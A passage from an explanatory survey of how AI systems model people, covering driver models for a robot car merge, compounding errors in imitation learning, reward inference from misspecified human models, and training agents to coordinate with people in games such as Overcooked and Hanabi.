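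The researchers first trained both kinds of driver model on recordings of the driver alone on the road. The two models then made very similar predictions, but the robot car behaved differently with each. To plan a merge, the robot car has to predict how the driver's plan would change if its own plan changed. The black-box model predicted that the driver would hardly react, because the recordings contained no other cars, so the robot car waited. The theory-of-mind model included a term for avoiding other cars, so it predicted that the driver would slow down for a car that pulled in ahead. With this model, the robot car could merge in front before it had any data on how the driver interacts with other cars.

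Much of this advantage came from one well-chosen term. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the theory-of-mind model would have done no better than the black box if they had started it differently and its recordings had contained no interaction.

More surprisingly, fresh on-policy data didn't help. The black-box model predicted that the driver would not make room, so the robot car let the driver pass. The new data then showed a driver passing, which was consistent with the prediction, and further rounds produced more of the same. The idealised version avoided this problem because the researchers supplied examples of the merge that the robot car would never have tried.

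The model-free result is weaker evidence about modelling people. The other methods had a model of how cars move and could plan ahead, while the model-free learner had to learn both how to drive and how the human driver behaves by trial and error. The merge also needs precise steering, and the random variation in the learner's actions made that hard to find.

### Why small errors grow

A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time on recorded behaviour can do much worse in use. Its mistakes change what the system does, and this leads to situations the recordings don't cover, where the predictor makes more mistakes.

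The simplest case is a system that copies a person for T steps. Suppose that in the situations found in the recordings it picks the wrong action with probability ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the worst case, in which the system is lost after its first mistake and gets every later step wrong:

- To make its first mistake at step t, the system must get t − 1 steps right and then one wrong. The probability of this is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, which is at most ε.
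- A first mistake at step t ruins T − t + 1 steps, counting step t itself.
- Multiplying the two and adding up over all t gives an expected number of ruined steps of at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The expected number of wrong steps grows in proportion to εT², where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps in the task. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the system can make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that each mistake can ruin. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the system gets on average about 2 steps wrong in a task of 20 steps and about 7 in a task of 40. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

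Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The designers train the system on recordings of an expert and let it act. They then ask what the expert would have done in each situation the system reached, add the answers to the dataset, and retrain the system on all the data. After several rounds, the dataset covers the situations that the system's mistakes lead to.

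The extra cost is then of order uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the system itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane can steer back, so u is small. In tasks where even an expert can't recover from some mistakes, such as driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

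Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later proved that the error of plain behaviour cloning can grow in proportion to T rather than T². Their proof assumes that the expert follows one fixed, deterministic rule, that the learner's class of policies contains that rule, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what the expert did. Under those conditions, consulting the expert during training has no general advantage. But people don't act deterministically, and any class of models is unlikely to contain their exact rule.

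Imitation errors can grow faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that a simple, smooth imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps small disturbances by itself. More complex policies can avoid this, for example by committing to several actions at a time. Recordings of perfect lane-keeping contain little about how to get back into the lane, but ordinary behaviour cloning can also avoid the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough.

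### What fresh data can't fix

The robot car in the merge was planning around the driver rather than copying them. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this kind of problem, in which a system learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. If the model is learned from a fixed set of recordings, the planner tends to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong. On-policy data corrects these errors because the system tries those plans and collects data showing that they are bad.

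The opposite error, where the model makes a good plan look bad, can persist because the system never tries that plan, as happened in the merge. Under Ross and Bagnell's guarantee, the system can compete with a better plan only to the extent that its exploration data covers the situations that plan would lead to. The robot car had no data on merging in front, so the guarantee did not protect it from this error.

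They solved this by collecting half of each new batch with the current policy and half from a separate source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter learning to hover and to circle with its nose pointing inwards. An earlier method, which used the expert only in the first round, improved for a while and then levelled off. The half-and-half method beat the earlier one on both manoeuvres, and at hovering it eventually did better than the expert.

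Exploration is harder to arrange when modelling a person. To test whether a driver will brake, a robot car has to cut in front of them. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people interacting with each other could replace some of this exploration when the robot's best action is one that people also take. For learning to merge, a few minutes of drivers cutting in front of one another might be more useful than weeks of motorway cruising.

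Companies that collect enough driving will record many such manoeuvres anyway. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained black-box models at Waymo, the self-driving car company, on 447,000 hours of human driving. As they increased computing power, along with model size and data, prediction error fell along a power law, so each doubling of computing power cut the error by about the same proportion. The models also drove better in simulation. For a given amount of training computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, perhaps because driving models need more data to capture rare manoeuvres.

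These improvements require more and more data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates that, beyond about 8,000 hours of data, reducing the error in a car's predicted final position by 1 per cent would take another 4,000 hours, and a 3 per cent reduction would take 29,000. Performance on lane changes, the closest thing in that data to the merge, improved slowly.

### Starting from competent behaviour

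Designers who can't collect much human data can start from a system that can already do the task. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, reason that people usually act closer to optimally than at random. They trained an agent by self-play in many kitchens of a cooking game, then used its weights as the starting point for behaviour cloning. The model could then use the scarce human data to learn how people differ from a good player, rather than how to play the game.

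They tested this on a simulated player that played one game in each of 40 kitchens, and used half of the games for training. A model cloned from scratch delivered no soups in the five test kitchens. Models that started from the self-play weights delivered soups and scored much closer to the simulated player.

Yet the two kinds of model were almost equally good at predicting the player's actions. Most of those actions were "wait", so the model trained from scratch could score well by overpredicting waiting. A kitchen assistant that practised with such a model would learn to work with someone who mostly stands still. Agents that practised with the model cloned from scratch did worse with the simulated player than agents that practised only with copies of themselves. Practising with the better models gave the best results in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by small margins. The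 study shows that the method can reduce the data needed, but it included no real players, so it doesn't show how large the reduction would be with people.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, did these steps in the opposite order. They cloned a driving policy from a small set of human recordings and froze it. They then trained a new policy by self-play, rewarding it for reaching its destination and penalizing it for crashing, leaving the road, or departing from the cloned policy's choices. The last penalty applied in the situations the new policy reached during self-play, so a little human data could influence 20 billion steps of practice, or about 60 years of driving.

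With 30 minutes of recordings, the new policy caused a collision in 0.7 per cent of test scenes, compared with 2.1 per cent for self-play without human data. An imitation system trained on 52 days of recordings caused collisions in 1.6 per cent. The new policy's collision rate was 1.4 per cent with ten minutes of recordings and 0.8 per cent with 30 hours, no better than with 30 minutes. The policy also left the road more often with human data, in 1.4 per cent of scenes compared with 0.6 per cent without it.

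These figures come from tests in which the other cars replayed recorded journeys and so could not react. The tests show that half an hour of data can teach a car to fit in around human traffic, but not whether the car has learned how people respond to it, which was the difficult part of the merge.

### A driver who breaks the assumptions

To test how much wrong assumptions matter, Swamy and colleagues altered the simulated driver in eight ways and left the theory-of-mind model's assumptions unchanged. One driver had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, and one swerved away whenever the robot car angled slightly towards its lane. Another drove slowly and stopped abruptly if a car came within two car lengths behind it. An "aggressive" driver tried to stay in front of the robot car.

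The theory-of-mind model did better at first with all of these drivers. The black-box model, which this time had examples of good merges, caught up in most cases but didn't overtake it. The theory-of-mind model also usually did better when the researchers trained both models only on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones.

This was partly luck. The robot car planned only a few steps ahead. The theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot, which made merging in front look like the best choice over those few steps. It wasn't the best choice over those steps given how the driver really behaved, but merging earned more reward over the whole drive, so the wrong prediction compensated for the planner's short horizon. With the black-box model, the robot car didn't make this mistake and earned less reward. Several of the other altered drivers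 were slower than the original, which made it easier to merge in front of them.

The apparent robustness to wrong assumptions is therefore the study's weakest finding. With a different planner or road, the same wrong prediction could cause a crash. Swamy and colleagues warn that they tested only one task, with hypothetical drivers, and they expect a black-box model to usually outperform a theory-of-mind model given enough of the right data. Their explanation for why on-policy data failed is more likely to apply to real drivers, because it doesn't depend on the details of the simulated driver.

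### When the system infers the wrong goal

The robot car already had its own goals and needed the human model only for prediction. A wrong model can do more damage if the system uses it to infer what someone wants and then pursues that goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate the model has to be.

They first proved that, when actions are continuous, an almost perfect model of people can still lead to a completely wrong conclusion. Suppose that people who hate hot food very occasionally add exactly 2.718 grams of chilli to a dish. A kitchen assistant whose model leaves out this habit will still predict their actions almost perfectly. But when a cook adds 2.718 grams, the assistant will conclude that the cook likes hot food, although this exact amount is strong evidence of the opposite.

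Real habits are rarely this perverse, and Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result. If θ* is the true list of reward weights and θ̃ the list that the system infers, then under certain conditions

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred weights. D is the average gap between how the person behaves and how the model predicts they will, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The positive number c depends on how sharply the action probabilities change with the weights. Halving D therefore halves the limit on the squared error.

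The main condition is, roughly, that if an action becomes less likely as a reward increases, it does not become more likely again as the reward increases further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The chilli habit breaks this condition, and so does a simple navigation problem that the researchers constructed. They also assume that the data would identify the true reward if the model were correct, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

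In their experiments, smaller errors in the human model did lead to smaller errors in the inferred reward. This held for simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and for a model trained to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play would conclude that they were aiming for a different spot. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the assumed model, the estimate of the pad's position improved.

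This is good evidence that a small error in the model needn't be disastrous. But the system had to infer only one number, and the researchers could move the model directly towards the truth because they already knew it. Designers working with real people don't know which changes would make their model more accurate.

The standard assumption that everyone is approximately rational can also be far from true. *Human irrationality* compared observers who made this assumption about a simulated person with observers who knew the person's bias. Wrongly assuming rationality reduced accuracy by far more than accuracy varied between one known bias and another. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes that they can see both will conclude that they value the small reward nearly as much as the large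 one.

### Changing the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to bring people's answers closer to the model instead of improving the model, which is the usual response to a poor fit.

They studied how people compare two short clips of behaviour. Most RLHF methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, known as its partial return. People may instead prefer the clip with lower regret, meaning that its decisions were closer to the best available. Suppose a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. In one clip, the van picks up a coin while driving away from its destination. In the other, it drives straight towards the destination but hasn't arrived when the clip ends. The first clip has the higher partial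 return, but the second has lower regret. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that regret fits people's answers better.

The researchers taught every participant the scoring rules, so they knew the true reward function and could check what a learner recovered from the answers. They then tried three ways of influencing the answers:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, to groups of about 40 people. Answers moved clearly towards whichever number was on the screen, although nobody had told the participants to use it.
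- They taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two numbers. This worked within the same game. When participants learned the method in one game and then judged clips from another, it worked for partial return but not for regret, possibly because regret is tiring to calculate.
- They changed the wording of the question for groups of nine. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had an effect on regret too small to distinguish from chance.

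In most cases, the reward functions learned from the influenced answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from a control group's answers. An exception was training people to use partial return, which moved their answers as intended but produced worse reward functions when they judged clips from the same game. In a version of the game with random outcomes, rewording the question to move people towards one model moved them significantly only towards another.

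Changing the wording takes almost no effort, so it is attractive when each user will answer only a few questions. But it relies on the assumption that the new question changes how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That assumption was safe in the experiment, because the researchers had told participants what to value, but it is less safe in a family kitchen. If the assistant keeps asking which dinner was the better decision, the cook may begin to judge dinners by cost and effort, and the assistant will learn less about which ones the family enjoyed.

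## When the task can be simulated

Simulated practice can reduce the amount of human data a system needs. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a driving policy that needed only half an hour of recordings because it also had 60 years of simulated driving. With a good enough simulator, designers might not need human data at all.

Researchers have mostly tested this idea with video games, which are easy to simulate because their rules are already software. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues ran a cooking game at 10 million steps a minute on a single graphics processor. At that speed, a training run of 3 billion steps takes about five hours. A person playing 400 steps a minute, the pace in an earlier study of the same game, would need about 14 years of nonstop play to complete as many.

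The simulator provides a kitchen for the agent to practise in, but no human partner. The simplest substitute is a copy of the agent, as in self-play.

### Opponents and partners

Self-play has produced agents that do well against human experts at Go, Dota and other competitive games, although they never played against people in training. People play differently from these agents, so the agents face a distribution shift when they play with people. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why this shift does little harm when the person is an opponent but a lot of harm when the person is a partner.

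In both games, the agent goes left or right, and then the person goes left or right. In the competitive game, the person tries to minimize the agent's score. The agent assumes the person will play perfectly, so it goes right, where it expects 3 points. The person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the collaborative game, both players receive the same score. The agent again assumes perfect play and goes left, because the best outcome on that side is worth 8. The person makes a mistake and both players get 1, the worst result in the game.

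Let u(a, b) be the agent's score when it plays a and the person replies with b. In the competitive game, the agent chooses the a with the highest value of min_b u(a, b), its score after the most damaging reply. No reply can push the score below that value, so the agent is safe even if it knows nothing about how people play. In the collaborative game, it chooses the a with the highest value of max_b u(a, b), its score after the most helpful reply. The score can't exceed that value, and it may be much lower if the person makes a mistake.

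Even two perfect players can fail to coordinate if there are several equally good ways to play. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. This worked well between the agents, but no person would immediately understand it.

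More self-play doesn't fix this. Jha and colleagues point out that in a competitive game, each copy of the agent gains by finding weaknesses in the other, so both keep meeting new strategies. In a cooperative game, once two copies have settled on a convention that works, neither gains by trying another, so the agent may play millions of games without meeting a partner who does things differently.

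### A cloned cook in the simulator

To test these ideas, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

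The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens. After dropping very short and very poor games, they had about 16 games per kitchen. They used half the games to clone a human model for training and the other half to clone a human proxy for testing. Both models were crude and sometimes got stuck repeating the same useless action, so the researchers added a rule that made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

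They then put the first model into the simulator and trained an agent beside it with reinforcement learning. In most kitchens, an agent that started this way relied on the model to do the work and never learned to play well. The researchers therefore started with self-play, in which the agent plays with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the model.

For comparison, other agents trained only by self-play or in a population of three agents that practised together. These agents scored very well with their usual partners but struggled to match the cloned model's score with the human proxy. The agent that had practised with the cloned model did much better with the proxy. It still scored less than an agent that had practised with the proxy itself, which shows how much the differences between the two human models lowered its score.

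This loss was much larger for an agent that planned its moves instead of learning them through practice. The planner did well with the proxy when it had an exact model of the proxy. When it used the other cloned model, the two players often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game. The researchers had removed all randomness from the players' choices to make planning feasible, which made loops harder to escape.

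Finally, 60 people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the cloned cook scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the results in each kitchen depended on how good the cloned cook was and how well the training had worked.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | How the agent that had practised with a cloned cook did with people |
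|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Players easily bump into each other | Better than the self-play agents, and better than pairs of people |
| Coordination Ring | Players block each other if they go round in opposite directions | Better than the self-play agents, and better than pairs of people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is closer to different equipment | The same from one starting position; from the other, training had worked badly and the agent left its partner most of the hard work |
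| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make and serve a soup alone | Less well, because the cloned cook was a poor model of people |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round | Less well, because the cloned cook was a poor model of people |

Over all five kitchens, its lead over both rivals was statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. A reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues pointed out that the error bars were separate in only two kitchens. The researchers had also excluded 41 games, some because the person did nothing and many because the person seemed more interested in testing the agent than in cooperating, for example by getting in its way. When they included the uncooperative games, the lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

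The effect was also smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even with someone standing in the way. People learned to stay out of its way, which the proxy could not do. A test with a fixed proxy can therefore exaggerate how much an inflexible agent would gain from a human model.

### Human likeness or variety

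Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The cloned cook acted more randomly than a self-play agent, so it led its partner into a wider variety of situations. Perhaps this variety helped, and it made no difference whether the cloned cook resembled a person.

They thought this unlikely. Training in a population should make an agent more robust, yet their population-trained agent had the same trouble as the self-play agent. A planner, which can work out what to do in any situation, also did badly when it assumed a perfect partner. But they admitted that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They wanted to train a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn general ways of coordinating that people would also use.

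If an agent needs a partner who behaves like a person, someone has to collect human data or make good assumptions about people. But a simulator can provide as much variety as the designers can pay for, if variety is all the agent needs.

### Practice partners of different skill

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested the second possibility with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start. Agents trained this way can settle on different conventions, such as going round the kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers saved a copy of each agent before training, when it could earn about half its final score, and at the end of training. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to play well with all of them.

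Practising with the less skilled partners was essential for this game. When paired with a human proxy, the new agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game. This fell to 4.7 when it had practised only with the 32 fully trained partners. An agent that had practised with just 12 partners, four of the 32 at three levels of skill each, delivered 8.4.

The researchers then recruited 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with different agents. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than every other agent, including one that had trained with a model that imitated people. People also preferred it to every other agent, although its lead over the one trained with the imitation model was barely significant (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. People stood still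 much more than the partner a self-play agent trains with. Training with an untrained partner gives an agent practice at dealing with a partner who stands still.

The rival's human model was trained on little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in 2019. They also set half aside for a proxy, which left the equivalent of two and a half games per kitchen for cloning the rival's practice partner. They report 12,000 steps per kitchen against 18,000 in 2019, but their figure seems to count each player's steps separately, while the 2019 figure counts steps of the game. If so, they had about 6,000 game steps per kitchen, a third as much data as in 2019. Their cloned models still showed the same pattern as the earlier ones, with better play in three kitchens and worse play in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

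The rival also trained with only one partner, while the winner trained with 96. The experiment therefore shows that a varied group of artificial partners can be better than a single crude human model, but human data might still add something. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two, and cite earlier work in which practising with several cloned models of humans made agents more robust. They also think the population in the 2019 study may have failed because it had only three agents, which can easily end up playing alike.

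### Practice in different kitchens

Jha and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains an agent by ordinary self-play with the same partner, but gives it a new task in a different kitchen each game.

They first tried it in a simple game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares. Self-play agents learned fixed habits, such as "I go up and you go down", and often failed with a partner that had learned the opposite. A Fictitious Co-Play agent could respond to either habit, but failed when the researchers moved the squares. Agents that had practised with the squares in random places did well with unfamiliar partners on a grid they had never seen, scoring 0.931 where a perfectly responsive player would score 0.955.

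For *Overcooked*, the researchers wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places the pots, onions, dishes and serving points at random, and sometimes rotates the result. It ensures that players can reach what they need and excludes the five original arrangements, which the researchers kept for testing. The test kitchens therefore had new arrangements of equipment but familiar walls, making them a more modest test than one might expect from the number of kitchens.

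Agents trained in a single kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored zero in all 100 newly generated kitchens. According to Jha and colleagues, they had learned sequences such as "move to the third cell from the left and interact", but not that onions go in pots. This is little evidence about how well they work with new partners, because an agent that can't use the pot will fail with anyone. It does show, however, that even after billions of steps of practice, an agent's skill can be too narrow for a household, where objects are often moved.

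The researchers then tested their agents with 80 people, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agent scored higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, although only the Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained in those kitchens. This supports the 2019 conjecture that self-play over arbitrary kitchens would produce more general ways of coordinating.

But E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training), which had also trained in the test kitchens, scored highest. E3T is a form of self-play in which the practice partner acts partly at random, while an additional network learns to predict the partner's actions. Its success fits the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely, because its practice partner is erratic but not modelled on people. The study did not include an agent trained with a human model, so it doesn't show whether a good human model would have led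 to a higher score.

People liked E3T less than its score would suggest. They answered seven questions about each partner, such as how well it adapted to them and how frustrating it was, and generally rated the cross-environment agents highest. A version of the cross-environment agent with some extra practice in the test kitchen had a significantly better overall rating than E3T. The original version collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that its tendency to get out of people's way lowered its score when those people played badly.

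### Varying both at once

Varied partners and varied kitchens each seem to help, but combining them worked poorly in one test. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partner to their changing kitchens, the average score with unfamiliar artificial partners in the original five kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They think the combination made training so noisy that it would have needed a larger network and more time.

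*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reports more success from choosing the practice games carefully. The researchers generated 6,000 small kitchens and used earlier versions of the agent as its partners. The training program favoured combinations of partner and kitchen in which the agent had scored badly. Methods designed for competitive games usually favour games in which the agent could have scored much more, but choosing by low score worked better here. In a test with 20 people, the agent beat three rivals in four of five unfamiliar kitchens, but not in the hardest. The researchers acknowledge that choosing by low score may select combinations too difficult to learn anything from.

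Zhang, Liang and colleagues reported a stronger result in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026). They trained six agents by self-play across generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again across many kitchens, and also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which it can only do well by anticipating what its partner will do.

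They tested it with 73 people in the same two kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used, and again left both out of its training. It scored higher than five other agents, including ones trained by Fictitious Co-Play and Cross-Environment Cooperation. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The study did not include E3T, the previous leader, so we don't know whether the new agent would beat it.

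Varied surroundings may not be enough, as a simpler task in the same study shows. Two players earn points only when both stay on the same one of two goals. With unfamiliar partners on unfamiliar maps, the agent trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation scored about half as much as the new agent. As in the heads-or-tails game, an agent's copies may share a private habit for choosing between two goals, even if practice on many maps has taught them what a goal looks like.

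*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) adds evidence for varying the partner's ability. Agents trained with varied suboptimal partners coordinated well with 40 people and got in their way less often. But neither this study nor the one by Zhang and colleagues shows how much a good human model would add. Measuring that would require comparing a group of varied partners built from plentiful human data with a group of the same size built through self-play.

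### When variety runs out

*Overcooked V2*, a newer version of the game, includes kitchens in which players have to establish a convention. Researchers often test agents on it through cross-play, pairing agents from separate training runs. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results for six such kitchens. Self-play agents averaged between 145 and 195 points with their own copies, but between −81 and 40 in cross-play. A version of self-play that adds states to the training improved the cross-play score in five of the six kitchens, but the score was still below zero in four. So training on a wider range of situations helps, but an agent still doesn't learn from it which convention its partner will use.

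Chirra and colleagues got much better results by asking language models to write the players as computer programs. They gave each model two hours, a description of the game, and a way to run its program against a copy of that program. They told each model to write a player that would coordinate well with players written independently. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged between 130 and 218 points in cross-play, far above all earlier methods. In some runs, the model wrote alternative partners to test its program against, much as the designers of Fictitious Co-Play had done by hand.

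These programs used no recordings of people playing, but the language models that wrote them had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This may have led separate runs to produce programs with the same assumptions about what a sensible partner would do. Chirra and colleagues note that people also rely on shared understanding when they coordinate with strangers. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and its programs still beat the earlier methods.

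No people took part in these tests, but for Hanabi the researchers used substitutes for human players. One was a program that follows a written set of conventions popular with people. Fable's programs scored 14.9 on average with this partner, and 20.3 when the model was given the conventions first. The convention-following program scores 21.1 with a copy of itself. An agent from earlier research, trained without human data, scored about 24 in cross-play with other agents of its type but only 5.2 with the convention-following program.

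The other substitutes were two bots trained on records of human games. Reading the conventions did not help Fable's programs play with these bots, and the programs' average score fell from 19.3 to 18.2. A written convention seems to be very useful with partners who follow it closely, but people's actual play may differ from it. Neural networks that practised by self-play while a program written from the conventions guided their choices did best with both kinds of partner, scoring up to about 22 with each. A few pages of human instructions can evidently steer much simulated practice towards conventions that people use.

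### Learning about a partner during the game

Training in a simulator happens before the agent meets anyone, but it can also teach the agent to adapt afterwards. The agents that Carroll and colleagues trained had no memory and chose each action based only on the current state of the kitchen. Most of the later agents adapt online. They keep a record of the game so far in their internal state, so they can act differently in the same kitchen state depending on what the partner has done. Jha and colleagues found that their method failed to learn without this kind of memory.

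Zhang and colleagues could tell from the internal state of their agent's memory, better than chance, whether its partner was an early, middle or late version, and their estimates became more accurate as the game went on. The estimates also carried over to people to some extent. The people placed in the most skilled group reported the most experience with the game on average.

The agent's actions also depended on its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, it held an onion and could use either of two pots. With a skilled partner, it tended to put the onion in the nearer pot, apparently because the partner was likely to add another, but with a weak partner, it tended to carry the onion to the other pot, where the onion would complete a soup and start it cooking.

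Without being told how, the agent learned to judge a partner by training with artificial partners of different ability, and this skill was useful with people. This is the best argument in these experiments for relying on adaptation. An agent may not need a pretrained human model if it has practised adapting to enough different partners, provided that some of them resemble people in the ways that matter.

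The tests with people have been too short to show much of this ability. Jha et al. and Zhang et al. used games of only 200 steps. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 steps, or four minutes, partly to compare how well the agents adapted during a game. Even that is far shorter than the time a family would spend with a kitchen assistant. Short games favour an agent that starts with good expectations, and we can learn little from them about how well an agent would know someone after a month.

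### Partners who want something else

The practice partners in Fictitious Co-Play differ in skill and habits, but they all trained to earn the same points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can leave an agent unprepared for people with other preferences. In one of the paper's kitchens, players can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away. All the self-play partners learned to make onion soup because it was more efficient. When an agent that had practised with them was paired with a person who preferred tomatoes, it added onions to the person's pot, and the mixed soup was worthless.

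Yu and colleagues therefore gave each practice partner its own hidden reward function. Like the driver's reward in the merging study, it was a weighted sum of features, here events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. They drew the weights at random, trained a partner for each set, and kept the partners that behaved most differently from one another. These made up half of the final group, and the rest were trained to earn the ordinary points.

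The new agent was much better at working with unusual partners. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, it scored 278, while three other agents scored between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues also tested it with 60 people, who first played freely and then played for the highest score they could get. People clearly preferred it during free play. When they played for points, it scored much higher than the other agents in the more complicated kitchens and about the same in the simpler ones.

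The researchers proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward function would lead a partner to play that way. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar fact to show why we can't infer people's values from their behaviour. The fact is useful here because a designer who wants varied practice partners only has to produce the behaviour and doesn't need to know whether the reward function matches what anyone wants. But the designer has to choose the list of events, and a preference that involves none of them, such as wanting to cook in silence, will probably not appear in the simulator.

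Even this agent pursued the game's points rather than its partner's preferences. It helped with tomato soup because finishing the soup earned points that spoiling it would have lost. The researchers also tested it with a scripted partner that kept putting dishes on the counters, and measured its success by the soups it still delivered. If a person had been laying out the dishes because they liked the look of it, the agent would have had no reason to help.

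The same limit applies to all the other agents. Their designers specified what counted as success, so the experiments tested coordination with people on a known task, not learning what people value. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward function and doesn't try to infer people's preferences. The experiments also encouraged people to pursue the same goal as the agent. Strouse and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each soup, and Carroll and colleagues excluded people who preferred to play around with the agent.

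Even so, the points did not capture everything people cared about. People scored the most points with E3T, but they would rather have played with an agent that kept out of their way. The researchers learned this by asking them, since nothing in the simulator represented how it feels to work with a partner. Training an agent for that would require adding a model of what people like, perhaps a language model playing the user.

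A family kitchen may have no agreed score. A simulator could still teach an assistant to find the pots, avoid collisions and notice whether the cook is a beginner. But if its designers rewarded it only for finished dinners, it would chop the onions even for a cook who enjoys chopping them, and more practice would make it faster without correcting the mistake. To do better, the assistant would have to treat the cook's goal as something it still has to learn, which nothing in these agents' training rewarded.

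## Language models as models of people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained a simulated cook to imitate people in recorded games, but it couldn't hold a conversation about its preferences. Designers can now ask a large language model to play a cook who is tired, dislikes coriander and has guests at seven, and get a fairly plausible conversation without recording any cooks first.

This ability comes from what developers train the models to predict. In pretraining, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The developers adjust its weights to lower −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the word that came next. People wrote most of the text, so this is behaviour cloning applied to writing on an enormous scale. A model that represents what annoys diners will better predict the next line of a restaurant review, and one that represents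 common mistakes will better predict the questions under a recipe. Pretraining therefore produces a rough human model covering almost everything people write about. The language models of 2019 were too weak to use in this way.

This changes two of the three conditions. Designers need less new human data for each task because the model already contains much of what it would learn from that data. They can also simulate more tasks, because the simulator can include a person who talks. The third condition changes less, because a language model, like a reward model, can only guess how a cook would rate a dinner.

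Text also leaves out a lot of what people do, since few people write down details like where they step when a pan boils over. What they write about themselves may also not match what they do. Researchers have therefore compared the models' predictions with records of people's choices.

### Predicting choices in experiments

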